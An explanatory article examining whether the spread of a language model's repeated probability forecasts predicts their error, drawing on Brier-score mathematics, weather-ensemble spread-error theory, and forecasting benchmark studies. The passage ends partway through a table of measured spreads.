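# Does the spread of a language model's repeated forecasts predict how wrong they are?

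## Probability forecasts by language models and how they are scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about the future with a probability, such as a 60% chance that a bill passes by June. The same model often gives a different probability when asked the same question again. Researchers can compute the spread, or standard deviation, of several answers in seconds, before the outcome is known. To find out whether the spread predicts how wrong a forecast will be, they have to compare many forecasts with outcomes.

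In the summer of 2023, forecasters were trying to judge whether the United Auto Workers would strike at any of Detroit's three big carmakers before September 19. Suppose a parts supplier had asked a language model this question five times, each in a new conversation, and got 35%, 50%, 55%, 70% and 90%. (The five answers are hypothetical, but the question is real. Schoenegger and Park (2023) put it to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*.) A run is one independent attempt that ends in one probability. The supplier needs a single number to make a decision about its stock, so it might take the mean, 60%, as its pooled forecast. But the runs have a spread of about 19 percentage points. If all five had fallen between 58% and 62%, the pooled forecast could still have been 60%, and most people would have trusted it more. The supplier has to decide whether the wide spread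 is a sign that the forecast may be wrong or just noise from the way the model produces text.

### Resolved questions and the Brier score

According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting question specifies an event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened, and the forecaster may use only information from before the forecast. The question is resolved once somebody has applied the rule and recorded yes (1) or no (0). The strike question resolved yes because the union walked out on September 15.

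Researchers mostly take resolved questions from existing collections, such as those on Metaculus and Polymarket. Metaculus is a website where members of the public compete at forecasting and moderators vet the questions. Polymarket is a prediction market where users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as the traders' joint probability. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. They argue that the questions have to be worded precisely because the contracts are settled in money.

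ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, combines questions from several such platforms with questions that a program generates from databases, on topics such as share prices and economic statistics. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reports in *The Copier Line* that each round has 250 questions of each kind. Epoch AI notes that the answers can't have been in any model's training data, because the benchmark covers only events whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

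The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The supplier's five runs would have scored as follows.

| Forecast | Brier score if the union strikes | Brier score if it does not |
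|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 70% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| Average score of the five runs | 0.1950 | 0.3950 |
| Score of the pooled forecast, 60% | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |

The 90% run scores very well in one column and very badly in the other, so a single question reveals little about a forecaster. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, describe the score as "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster can expect the best average over many questions by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. Forecasts of 90% and 50% both average 0.25, which is worse.

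A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. If most of the events asked about don't happen, a forecaster can score well by giving every question the same low probability. Li and colleagues therefore compared models with a constant forecast equal to the base rate, the share of questions that resolved yes. On questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the constant forecast scored about 0.216. Four Claude models without search access did only a little better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty, so they are not comparable with raw scores from a Metaculus tournament.

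ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, as a percentage. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50%. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes about 70.6%. Kučinskas and colleagues point out that a forecaster would get this result by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts found that human crowds' forecasts generally matched event rates, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

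Good calibration does not guarantee accuracy. A forecaster who gives the base rate for every question is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts do not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In a standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues also use, the average Brier score equals reliability (the calibration error) minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate groups of events with different frequencies) plus a term for how evenly the outcomes divide between yes and no.

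All of this requires many past forecasts with known outcomes. In early September, the supplier has only five forecasts for one question, and its outcome isn't known yet. The spread of those forecasts is a tempting guide to their error because it can be calculated without the outcome.

### Why runs differ

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random using these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A different token early on can change the reasoning that follows. For example, one run might start from how often past contract talks ended in a strike and another from the union president's latest speech, leading them to different probabilities of a strike.

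Search adds more variation. Xu and colleagues describe a forecasting agent as a loop in which the model picks an action, such as a search query, adds the result to what it has gathered, and repeats until it issues a forecast. Two runs with slightly different first queries may retrieve different articles, so their later steps are based on different evidence. Some developers seek this variety. GreeneiBot2, which won a Metaculus tournament for forecasting programs in spring 2026, runs several research processes in parallel and combines multiple runs, according to its maker's description as reported by Metaculus.

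The same spread can have different causes. If every run starts from the same articles, the spread comes from the model reaching different conclusions from the same evidence. If each run does its own search, the spread also comes from differences in the evidence found.

### Chance in the world and ignorance in the forecaster

Aleatory uncertainty lies in the event itself. The best forecast for a fair coin toss is 50%, which scores 0.25 every time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the forecaster's ignorance. The forecaster lacks some fact, or has misjudged its importance, and could in principle do better.

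Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. In early September 2023, union officials knew things about their plans that outsiders did not, so part of an outsider's uncertainty about the strike was ignorance. But the talks could probably still have gone either way, and no amount of reading would have removed that part of the uncertainty. The boundary between the two depends on what a forecaster could have found out at the time. It is hard to locate afterward because we can observe whether a one-off event happened but not how likely it was.

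Spread can be a sign of ignorance. The five runs on the supplier question gave five different probabilities of a strike, so at least four were wrong, whatever the true chance was. Spread does not measure how much of the outcome is due to chance. Every run should give 50% for a coin toss, so the spread should be zero, but the Brier score would still be 0.25. A small spread does not rule out ignorance either, because all five runs can lack the same fact.

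### How accurate the forecasts have become

GPT-4 forecast poorly on its own. Schoenegger and Park entered it in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 participants. For each of 23 yes-or-no questions, they opened one chat, told the model to act as a superforecaster, and gave it the background and resolution criteria from Metaculus. GPT-4 could not revise its forecasts. For fairness, they compared each forecast with the median of the human crowd at the end of the same day.

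GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, and the crowd's was 0.07. The crowd's forecast was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions, and GPT-4's score was not statistically distinguishable from the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. The gap of 0.13 between GPT-4 and the crowd is large enough to show up even in this small sample. The experiment used a single run per question, so it could not measure the spread of repeated forecasts.

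Performance improved once developers added search and pooled forecasts. Li and colleagues recount that in 2024 a news-retrieving system from Halawi and colleagues was nearly as well calibrated as human crowds, and a pool of twelve models rivaled a crowd on 31 Metaculus questions. Later studies compared models with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that their scores "ostensibly surpass the human crowd" but fell significantly short of the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The general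 public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year.

The developers of the AIA Forecaster, a search-based system, reported that November that it had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that Cassi's ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. The institute noted a serious limitation. Its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment to account for people and machines answering different questions at different times.

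Market prices complicate the result further. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, mainly to the old human data and to models copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on questions from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus checked 527 entries on the benchmark in August 2026 and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price in their prompt. None, including the superforecasters, did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models had a Brier Index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have reached 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Forecasters therefore score similarly on these questions partly because they all start from the same good estimate.

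Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison in one respect, because its professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question, on a scale where zero means equal performance. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for that summer, far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still held the top four places when people and bots were ranked together.

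*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, compares such results to exhibition matches. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, claiming that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems. The Metaculus figures seem to support the claim that AI forecasters equal top humans, but whether they beat them is still open.

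### Single runs and pooled forecasts

The supplier cannot tell from a good average score which forecasts will be wrong. The spread of repeated forecasts might help, but it could predict the error of a single run without predicting the error of the pooled forecast.

In the table above, single runs score 0.195 on average if the union strikes, and the pooled forecast scores 0.160. If there is no strike, the figures are 0.395 and 0.360. The gap is 0.035 in both cases because it depends only on how far the runs lie from their own mean. This gap is the average penalty for relying on one run picked at random, and it grows with the spread even if the model has no information about labor disputes. If a test finds more error in single runs where spread is high, this arithmetic may therefore explain nearly all of the result.

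Pooling the runs removes the penalty. The supplier then needs to know whether pooled forecasts like this 60% tend to be further from the truth when the runs scatter widely. The arithmetic does not guarantee this. The runs could be scattered evenly around the right answer, in which case the pooled forecast is fine and the wide spread is a false alarm. Anyone who already has five runs will normally pool them, so for most users the pooled forecast's error is the one that matters.

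## What the spread of repeated forecasts can say about error

### The penalty for relying on one run

The gap between the average run and the pooled forecast comes from an identity called the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied to groups of neural networks. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), it appears in the form that suits a yes-or-no question:

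average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of the pooled forecast + variance of the runs

The variance is the square of the spread, or the average squared distance of the runs from their own mean.

To prove this, let y be the outcome (1 or 0), p the mean of the runs, and pᵢ one run. The difference between a run and the outcome, pᵢ − y, equals (pᵢ − p) + (p − y). Squaring this sum gives (pᵢ − p)² + (p − y)² + 2(pᵢ − p)(p − y). Averaging over the runs removes the last term, because the runs' differences from their own mean add up to zero. The remaining terms are the variance of the runs and the Brier score of the pooled forecast. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for a weighted mean.

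The parts supplier's five runs differ from their mean of 60% by −25, −10, −5, +10 and +30 percentage points. The squares of these differences average 0.035, which is the gap in both columns of the earlier table.

Krogh and Vedelsby called the variance "ambiguity" and pointed out that it can be measured on data without known answers. But the other term, the pooled forecast's own score, still depends on the outcome.

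A spread of 5 points adds 0.0025 to the average run's Brier score, and a spread of 20 points adds 0.04. Even if the pooled forecast had the same average Brier score at every level of spread, a graph of single-run scores against variance would still follow a line with a slope of 1.

The guarantee that pooling beats the average run applies to the mean, not the median. The median of the supplier's runs is 55%, which scores 0.2025 if the union strikes, slightly worse than the average run's 0.195. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) describes squared error with an arithmetic mean as the only known case where the problem of defining diversity might be considered solved. The choice between mean and median may matter little in practice. On a set of ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same score for the mean of ten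 runs (0.1140) as for the median (0.1138).

A single run picked at random for each question scored 0.1182, which is 0.0042 higher than the score for the mean of ten runs. The square root of that difference is 0.065, so the runs typically had a spread of about 6.5 percentage points. This is a root-mean-square figure, so a few questions with very wide spread count heavily. It is also approximate, because the randomly picked runs may have scored better or worse than usual. Elsewhere in the same report, Alur and colleagues give 0.1199 for forecasts without pooling, which would imply a spread of about 7.7 points.

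Pooling was worth doing, but it lowered the error score by only 0.0042, less than 4% of the single run's score.

The decomposition also explains why the benefit of extra runs tapers off. Let v be the variance of the system's forecasts over a very large number of independent runs. The mean of n runs then has a variance of v/n, which is the penalty random scatter adds to the pooled forecast's expected score. Going from one run to five removes 80% of the original penalty, and going from five to fifteen removes only another 13%. Alur and colleagues saw this pattern on 1,610 prediction-market questions, where the score improved sharply up to five runs and modestly from five to fifteen.

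### What remains after pooling

The pooled forecast's expected score depends on the event's true probability, q. The event happens with probability q, in which case the forecast p scores (1 − p)². Otherwise it scores p². Weighting the two cases and rearranging gives

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The squared distance (p − q)² is the excess error, which a better forecaster could avoid. The other part, q(1 − q), is the irreducible error, which remains even when p = q. The supplier doesn't know q, the true chance of a strike, but we can calculate the expected score of the 60% forecast for several possible values of q.

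| True probability of a strike | Excess error | Irreducible error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

If the true chance is 90%, a 60% forecast is 30 points too low, yet its expected score is better than that of a perfect forecast of a 60% event, because events with a true chance of 90% are easier to score well on. Such differences between questions can outweigh the differences between forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in performance on ForecastBench questions to question difficulty.

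The excess error has two sources of its own. If m is the mean that the model would reach over a very large number of runs, the expected score of a forecast pooled from n independent runs is

v/n + (m − q)² + q(1 − q)

To estimate v/n from the runs, statisticians first estimate v by dividing the sum of the squared distances by n − 1 instead of n, because the runs tend to lie closer to their own mean than to the long-run mean. This gives a variance of about 0.044 for the supplier's five runs, and dividing that by five gives 0.009. The square root is about 9 percentage points, so the long-run mean could easily be 50% or 70% instead of 60%. The supplier could estimate it much more closely by paying for another hundred runs.

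More runs would not reduce the shared error, (m − q)². If every run leaves out the same fact about the negotiations, averaging a thousand runs does not correct the resulting error. More runs also would not change the irreducible error, which depends on the event and not on the model.

One of Murphy's experiments shows how much spread depends on the design of the forecasting system. Murphy's agent keeps a running summary of its evidence and a current probability. On prediction-market questions, adding this summary cut the average spread from 9.4 points to 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 with Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it slightly with GPT-5.4. The irreducible error was the same with and without the summary because the questions were the same.

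The mean of five runs also became more accurate for both Gemini models. For Pro, the Brier Index on market questions rose from 78.9 to 84.2, equivalent to the Brier score falling from about 0.045 to 0.025. A reduction in v/n can explain only a small part of that fall. With an average spread of 9.4 points, v/n for five runs is roughly 0.002, although it would be larger if a few questions had very wide spread. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from a smaller shared error. The summary reduced both spread and shared error in these two models, but this doesn't show whether a given model has more shared error on the questions where its runs scatter more, which is what the supplier needs to know.

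### Why spread and error both rise toward 50%

Spread will usually correlate with the pooled forecast's Brier score, even if it carries no information about shared error, because both tend to be larger for forecasts near 50%.

Each run's forecast lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much the forecasts can scatter around their mean, p. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number itself, so the average of the squared forecasts is at most p. The variance equals that average minus p², so it is at most p(1 − p). It reaches this limit only if every forecast is either 0 or 1.

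The expected score of a calibrated forecast follows the same formula. Among events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns probability p, a fraction p happen, and the forecasts score (1 − p)² for those events and p² for the rest. The average score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

| Pooled forecast | Largest possible spread | Expected Brier score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
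| 2% or 98% | 14 points | 0.0196 |
| 5% or 95% | 22 points | 0.0475 |
| 20% or 80% | 40 points | 0.16 |
| 35% or 65% | 48 points | 0.2275 |
| 50% | 50 points | 0.25 |

Real runs seldom come near these limits. Still, runs that average 5% have little room below them and usually bunch together, while runs that average 50% can vary in both directions. Suppose 100 questions each have a pooled forecast of 5% and a spread of 2 points, and another 100 each have a pooled forecast of 50% and a spread of 12 points. If the forecasts are calibrated, the first group will score about 0.05 and the second 0.25. The pooled forecasts alone would predict this difference, even though spread seems to predict error extremely well here.

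A test of spread therefore has to compare questions with similar pooled forecasts or adjust statistically for the pooled forecast. Otherwise, spread may appear to predict error only because forecasts near 50% have worse Brier scores than forecasts near 0 or 100%.

A forecast of exactly 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so spread can't predict the score. Spread could still be a sign of ignorance. If the true probability is 90%, a forecast of 50% has an excess error of 0.16 and an irreducible error of 0.09. If the true probability is 50%, the excess error is zero and the irreducible error is 0.25. A forecaster would want to tell these cases apart, but the score is the same in both.

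For any other pooled forecast, spread adds information about the Brier score only if events come true at different rates when the spread is high and when it is low. Take all the questions with the same pooled forecast p and about the same spread, and let r be the share of those events that happen. Their average Brier score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = p² + r(1 − 2p)

Once p is fixed, r is the only thing in this formula that can vary with spread.

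For a pooled forecast of 80%, the average score is 0.64 − 0.6r, where r is the fraction of events that happen. Suppose that 80% of the events happen when the runs agree closely, but only 65% happen when they scatter. The average score is then 0.16 for the forecasts that agree and 0.25 for those that scatter. A forecaster who saw a difference this large over enough questions would be right to trust the scattered forecasts less.

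Lowering the scattered forecasts from 80% to 65% would improve their average score only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2275. Improving it further would require information that separates the events that will happen from those that won't.

The difference could also go the other way. Five runs that all give 80% have the same mean as four runs of 95% and one of 20%. If the lone 20% comes from a run that misread an article, events like this may happen about 95% of the time. The expected score would then be 0.07, and the forecast with the wide spread would be safer. This is at least plausible, because Alur and colleagues found that the randomness of language models produces occasional outliers, and that pushing averaged forecasts away from 50% made them more accurate. Researchers need resolved questions to find out whether wide spread makes a forecast of 80% too high or too low, because the mathematics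 does not determine this.

### When spread should match error

Weather forecasters have studied the relationship between spread and error for decades. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run produces its own temperature for, say, next Tuesday. Each run is called a member, and the set of members is an ensemble. If the ensemble represents the uncertainty correctly, the real temperature should behave like one more member. The truth and the members are then exchangeable, meaning that swapping the truth with any member would leave their joint probabilities unchanged.

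Under this condition the average spread determines the average error. Suppose that on a given day the members and the real temperature are independent draws from one distribution with variance v. The average squared distance from the center of the distribution is v/n for the mean of n members and v for the real temperature. The average squared distance between the two is therefore v + v/n, or v(n + 1)/n. With five members this is 1.2 times the variance, and with 50 it is 1.02 times. According to *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025), Fortin and colleagues proved in 2014 that the result holds whenever the truth is exchangeable with the members, even if they are not independent.

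Fortin and colleagues' work is the basis of a common diagnostic, the spread-error ratio:

spread-error ratio = √((n + 1)/n) × spread / error

Here the spread is the square root of the average variance, and the error is the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. Exchangeability would produce a ratio of spread to error near 1. A ratio below 1 means that the members agree more closely than their accuracy warrants, which meteorologists call underdispersion. Underdispersion is still common in new systems. *STIPP* (Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a machine-learning model with 16-member forecasts for 122 weather stations in the French Alps. All three were underdispersed for temperature, humidity and wind, except at some of the earliest hours.

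A flawed ensemble can still have a ratio of 1. Dirkson and Buehner simulated forecasts that were 0.3 units too low on average and varied too much over time, with a variance of 1.09 against 1.00 for the real weather. The bias added 0.09 to the squared error, and the extra variation added 0.09 to the variance within the ensemble. The two faults canceled, so the standard comparison showed a perfect match even though the truth regularly lay in the upper part of the ensemble. They found a similar cancellation, between two different faults, in Canada's operational temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States.

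They also show that widening an ensemble can be the wrong response to underdispersion. In one simulated case, the spread was smaller than the error, but the fault was that every member swung twice as far from normal conditions as the weather did. Halving each member's departure from normal corrected this and made the spread even smaller. A language model whose runs are all too extreme could have the same problem. Moving its forecasts toward the base rate would make them more accurate and bring the runs closer together.

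This relationship describes averages over many days. It is weaker for the individual cases the supplier asks about, even with an ideal ensemble. Suppose a large ensemble's forecasts follow a bell curve with a spread of 2 degrees, and that this uncertainty is exactly right. Half the time the ensemble mean will be within about 1.3 degrees of the real temperature, and about one time in twenty it will be off by more than 4 degrees. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that an estimate of uncertainty from spread should itself be probabilistic, since errors vary so much at any given spread.

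Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and accuracy. If the spread were the same every day, it could equal the average error but could not predict which days would have larger errors. They expect the correlation to be higher where spread varies a lot from day to day, and spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) therefore compares the observed correlation with the highest theoretically possible value. A correlation of 0.3 might be well below that maximum for one ensemble and close to it for another.

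### Applying the condition to probabilities

The spread-error ratio does not carry over directly to yes-or-no questions. When a weather model forecasts temperature, its members and the outcome are all temperatures, so the outcome can be compared to another member. The supplier's runs are probabilities between 35% and 90%, while the outcome is either 0 or 1. If every run gave exactly the true probability q, the spread would be zero but the error would still average q(1 − q), so even a perfect forecaster would have a ratio of zero.

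For the AIA Forecaster, the figures above give a ratio of about 0.21 to 0.25. The ratio is this low mostly because chance plays a large role in single events, though a meteorologist would call a temperature ensemble with the same ratio badly underdispersed.

A better analogy replaces the real temperature with the event's true probability, q. People implicitly assume that q behaves like one more run when they treat the range of several runs as a margin of error. If it does, the expected excess error of the pooled forecast is v(n + 1)/n. For the supplier, that would be about 0.05, so the 60% forecast would typically be about 23 points from the true probability.

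Nobody can check the assumption on a single question, because q is never observable, but the AIA Forecaster's averages allow a rough check. Under the assumption, the mean of ten runs should have an excess error between 0.005 and 0.007, depending on which single-run score one starts from. Alur and colleagues cut the score on these questions by 0.0064 using only a fixed formula that pushes every pooled forecast away from 50%. This one correction removed about as much excess error as the assumption allows in total, which suggests that the runs shared a good deal of error.

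### Disagreement as an estimate of error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and counted how often two networks gave different answers for the same new photograph. This disagreement rate was very close to the networks' error rate. It could have been anywhere from zero, if both networks made the same mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same photograph.

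Networks trained on different photographs were wrong 34.1% of the time on average, and two of them disagreed 35.4% of the time. For networks trained on the same photographs and differing only in their random starting values, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%. In either case, someone without the correct answers could have estimated the error rate to within about three percentage points by measuring how often two networks disagreed.

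Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. If 70% of the networks label a photograph as a cat and the rest label it as a dog, two networks picked at random disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. If the networks are calibrated as a group, 70% of all such photographs really show cats, and a random network mislabels 30% of them. The other 30% show dogs, and a random network mislabels 70% of those. The error rate is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 42%. For any share q of networks that choose cat, both rates are 2q(1 − q).

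The equality holds only on average across photographs. Jiang and colleagues note that disagreement is higher than error on many photographs and lower on many others, and that these differences cancel out. So even in this favorable setting, disagreement about one photograph does not necessarily equal the chance of a mistake on it.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. Checking whether the networks are calibrated on a new set of photographs requires the answers, and anyone who has the answers can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues concede that needing the answers would defeat the purpose, but they think calibration may be safe to assume when the new photographs resemble the old ones.

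Without calibration, the rate at which a model's answers disagree can be far from the rate at which they are wrong. In Kirsch and Gal's example, class A is correct 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 20%. Two answers drawn from the model disagree 32% of the time, while a single answer is wrong 62% of the time.

Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays the same as disagreement rises. Using 25 networks, they found that it got worse, both on familiar kinds of photographs and on a set that included unfamiliar ones. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the cases where a user would most want to rely on it. But the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, which they regard as a real pattern that the calibration theory does not explain. This pattern is encouraging for anyone who only wants to rank cases by reliability, since ranking does not require the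 disagreement and error rates to be equal.

Their other objection, which matters more for forecasts, is that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, so it can't separate missing knowledge from chance. Each network gives a definite answer, cat or dog, whereas each run of a forecasting system gives a probability. To get definite answers from the runs, the supplier could draw "strike" or "no strike" for each one, using the probability it gives. If the long-run mean is 60%, answers from two independent runs disagree 48% of the time, because 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The rate would be the same if every run gave exactly 60%, with no spread.

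For yes-or-no forecasts, then, this kind of disagreement depends only on the long-run mean, p. It is twice p(1 − p), the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast, so the supplier could calculate it from the pooled forecast without looking at the spread. The theorem gives no reason to expect a 60% forecast from scattered runs to be worse than a 60% forecast from runs that agree.

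## Drawing the forecasts and measuring their spread

Before drawing several forecasts, the parts supplier has to decide which steps each run should repeat. It could collect news articles once and ask a model for five probabilities based on them, or it could have the model run a new search for each of the five forecasts.

### What to vary between runs

The simplest option is to send the same prompt to the same model several times. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, so each repeat produces new reasoning as well as a new number. The supplier could also keep the reasoning fixed and ask only for the probability. The spread would then show how much the model's probability varies when the reasoning stays the same. For example, the same paragraph about stalled talks might lead to 65% in one run and 75% in the next.

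A higher temperature generally widens this scatter without changing the information the model has, so spreads measured at different temperatures are not comparable. Some scatter remains at a temperature of zero because, according to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, small numerical differences in the computation also change the output, and users generally can't prevent them. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether cancer trials would be completed. The forecasts for a typical trial had a spread of about two percentage points both for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, run at a temperature of zero, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, run at a default temperature that users can't change.

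Having the model reason afresh from the same evidence for each forecast shows whether it is unsure how to interpret that evidence, such as how much weight to give a threat by the union president. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* collected the evidence for each question once, then gave every model the same text and drew three forecasts from each.

Running a new search for each forecast also exposes gaps in the evidence. Suppose the forecasts are near 80% when the search finds a report on the union's strike preparations and near 40% when it doesn't. The forecast then depends on whether the search finds that report, and the supplier can read it directly.

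The supplier can separate the effect of searching from the effect of reasoning by doing three searches and asking for three forecasts from each set of results. With equal numbers of forecasts per search,

total variance = average variance within a search + variance of the searches' means

Suppose the forecasts are 40, 42 and 44% from one search, 53, 55 and 57% from another, and 66, 68 and 70% from a third. The variance within each search is 2.7 squared points, and the variance of the three search means is 112.7. The total spread is 10.7 points, and differences between the searches account for 98% of the variance. More forecasts from the same search results would be nearly useless here, but it would probably be worth finding out why one search led to an average of 42% and another to 68%.

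Rewording the question shows how much the forecasts depend on details that should not matter. The supplier could ask for the chance of a strike in some runs and the chance of no strike in others, then subtract the second from 100%. The new wording must keep the same resolution rule, because "before September 19" and "by September 19" describe different events and forecasts for them could rightly differ. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, reports that calibration stayed stable for most models when the prompt changed. Calibration is measured across many forecasts, so individual forecasts could still have moved up or down.

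Using different models can reveal knowledge that one model lacks in every run, but it also introduces differences in software and data. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports four systems' forecasts of whether Apple's share price would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. It did not. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research gave a probability of 75%, its o3-deep-research 45%, an open-source research agent 43%, and the researchers' own system, AuditForecast, 19%. The latest price in the 75% report was from May 13, while the other three used prices from May 18 or later. The open-source agent and AuditForecast both ran on GPT-5.4, so a difference in models can't explain their 24-percentage-point gap.

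Models' answers can also reflect tendencies that have little to do with the question. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score companies' earnings calls and found no significant link between the models' disagreement and financial analysts' disagreement, the size of the analysts' errors, or trading activity. If the models had disagreed because some calls were ambiguous, analysts should have disagreed more after those calls too. Scoring a text is a different task from forecasting an event, but a supplier that adds a second model should still check whether that model tends to give higher numbers. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

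### Five runs on the "Gulf of America" question

In January 2025, President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. A Metaculus tournament asked whether the geography website WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before July 1. Murphy ran a forecasting agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro on this question five times. Every run started at 50% and dropped after early searches turned up reasons for doubt. The runs then diverged as different queries returned different evidence. The final forecasts had a mean of 57% and a spread of 20 points. The question resolved no, so the pooled forecast had a Brier score of 0.325.

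The lowest run ended at 28% and scored 0.078. After its first search, the agent forecast 5%, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then looked up a WorldAtlas page, considered the executive order and Google Maps' label change, and raised its forecast to 65%. It stayed there through seven more search steps, even after learning that WorldAtlas uses static map images. It dropped to 28% only when it submitted its forecast, on the grounds that such sites take one to three years to update.

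Murphy notes that this last drop came from combining evidence the agent already had, so different searches can't explain the whole spread. The other four runs averaged about 64%, so if the agent had submitted the 65% it held one step earlier, the pooled forecast would also have been about 64% and the spread would have been 12 to 14 points. The reasoning in that single step therefore contributed about a third of the spread.

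A wide spread accompanied a poor forecast here, but Murphy chose the question as an illustration, so it can't show how often the two occur together. Someone who looked only at the spread would also have missed the most useful information, the point about static maps in the run with the lowest forecast.

### How much runs differ in practice

Several studies have measured the spread of repeated answers over many questions. In one of them, *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies. The model predicted how optimistic each officer would say they were about the US economy, from 0 to 100, but did not forecast events.

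| Study | What each run repeated | Runs and questions | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Whole forecast with searches, using GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini | 5 runs on 50 Polymarket events | Mean 4.1 and 3.9 |
| Murphy, agent without a running summary | Whole forecast with searches, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 runs on 200 market questions | Mean 9.4 |
| Murphy, agent with a running summary | Whole forecast with searches, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 runs on the same questions | Mean 3.0 |
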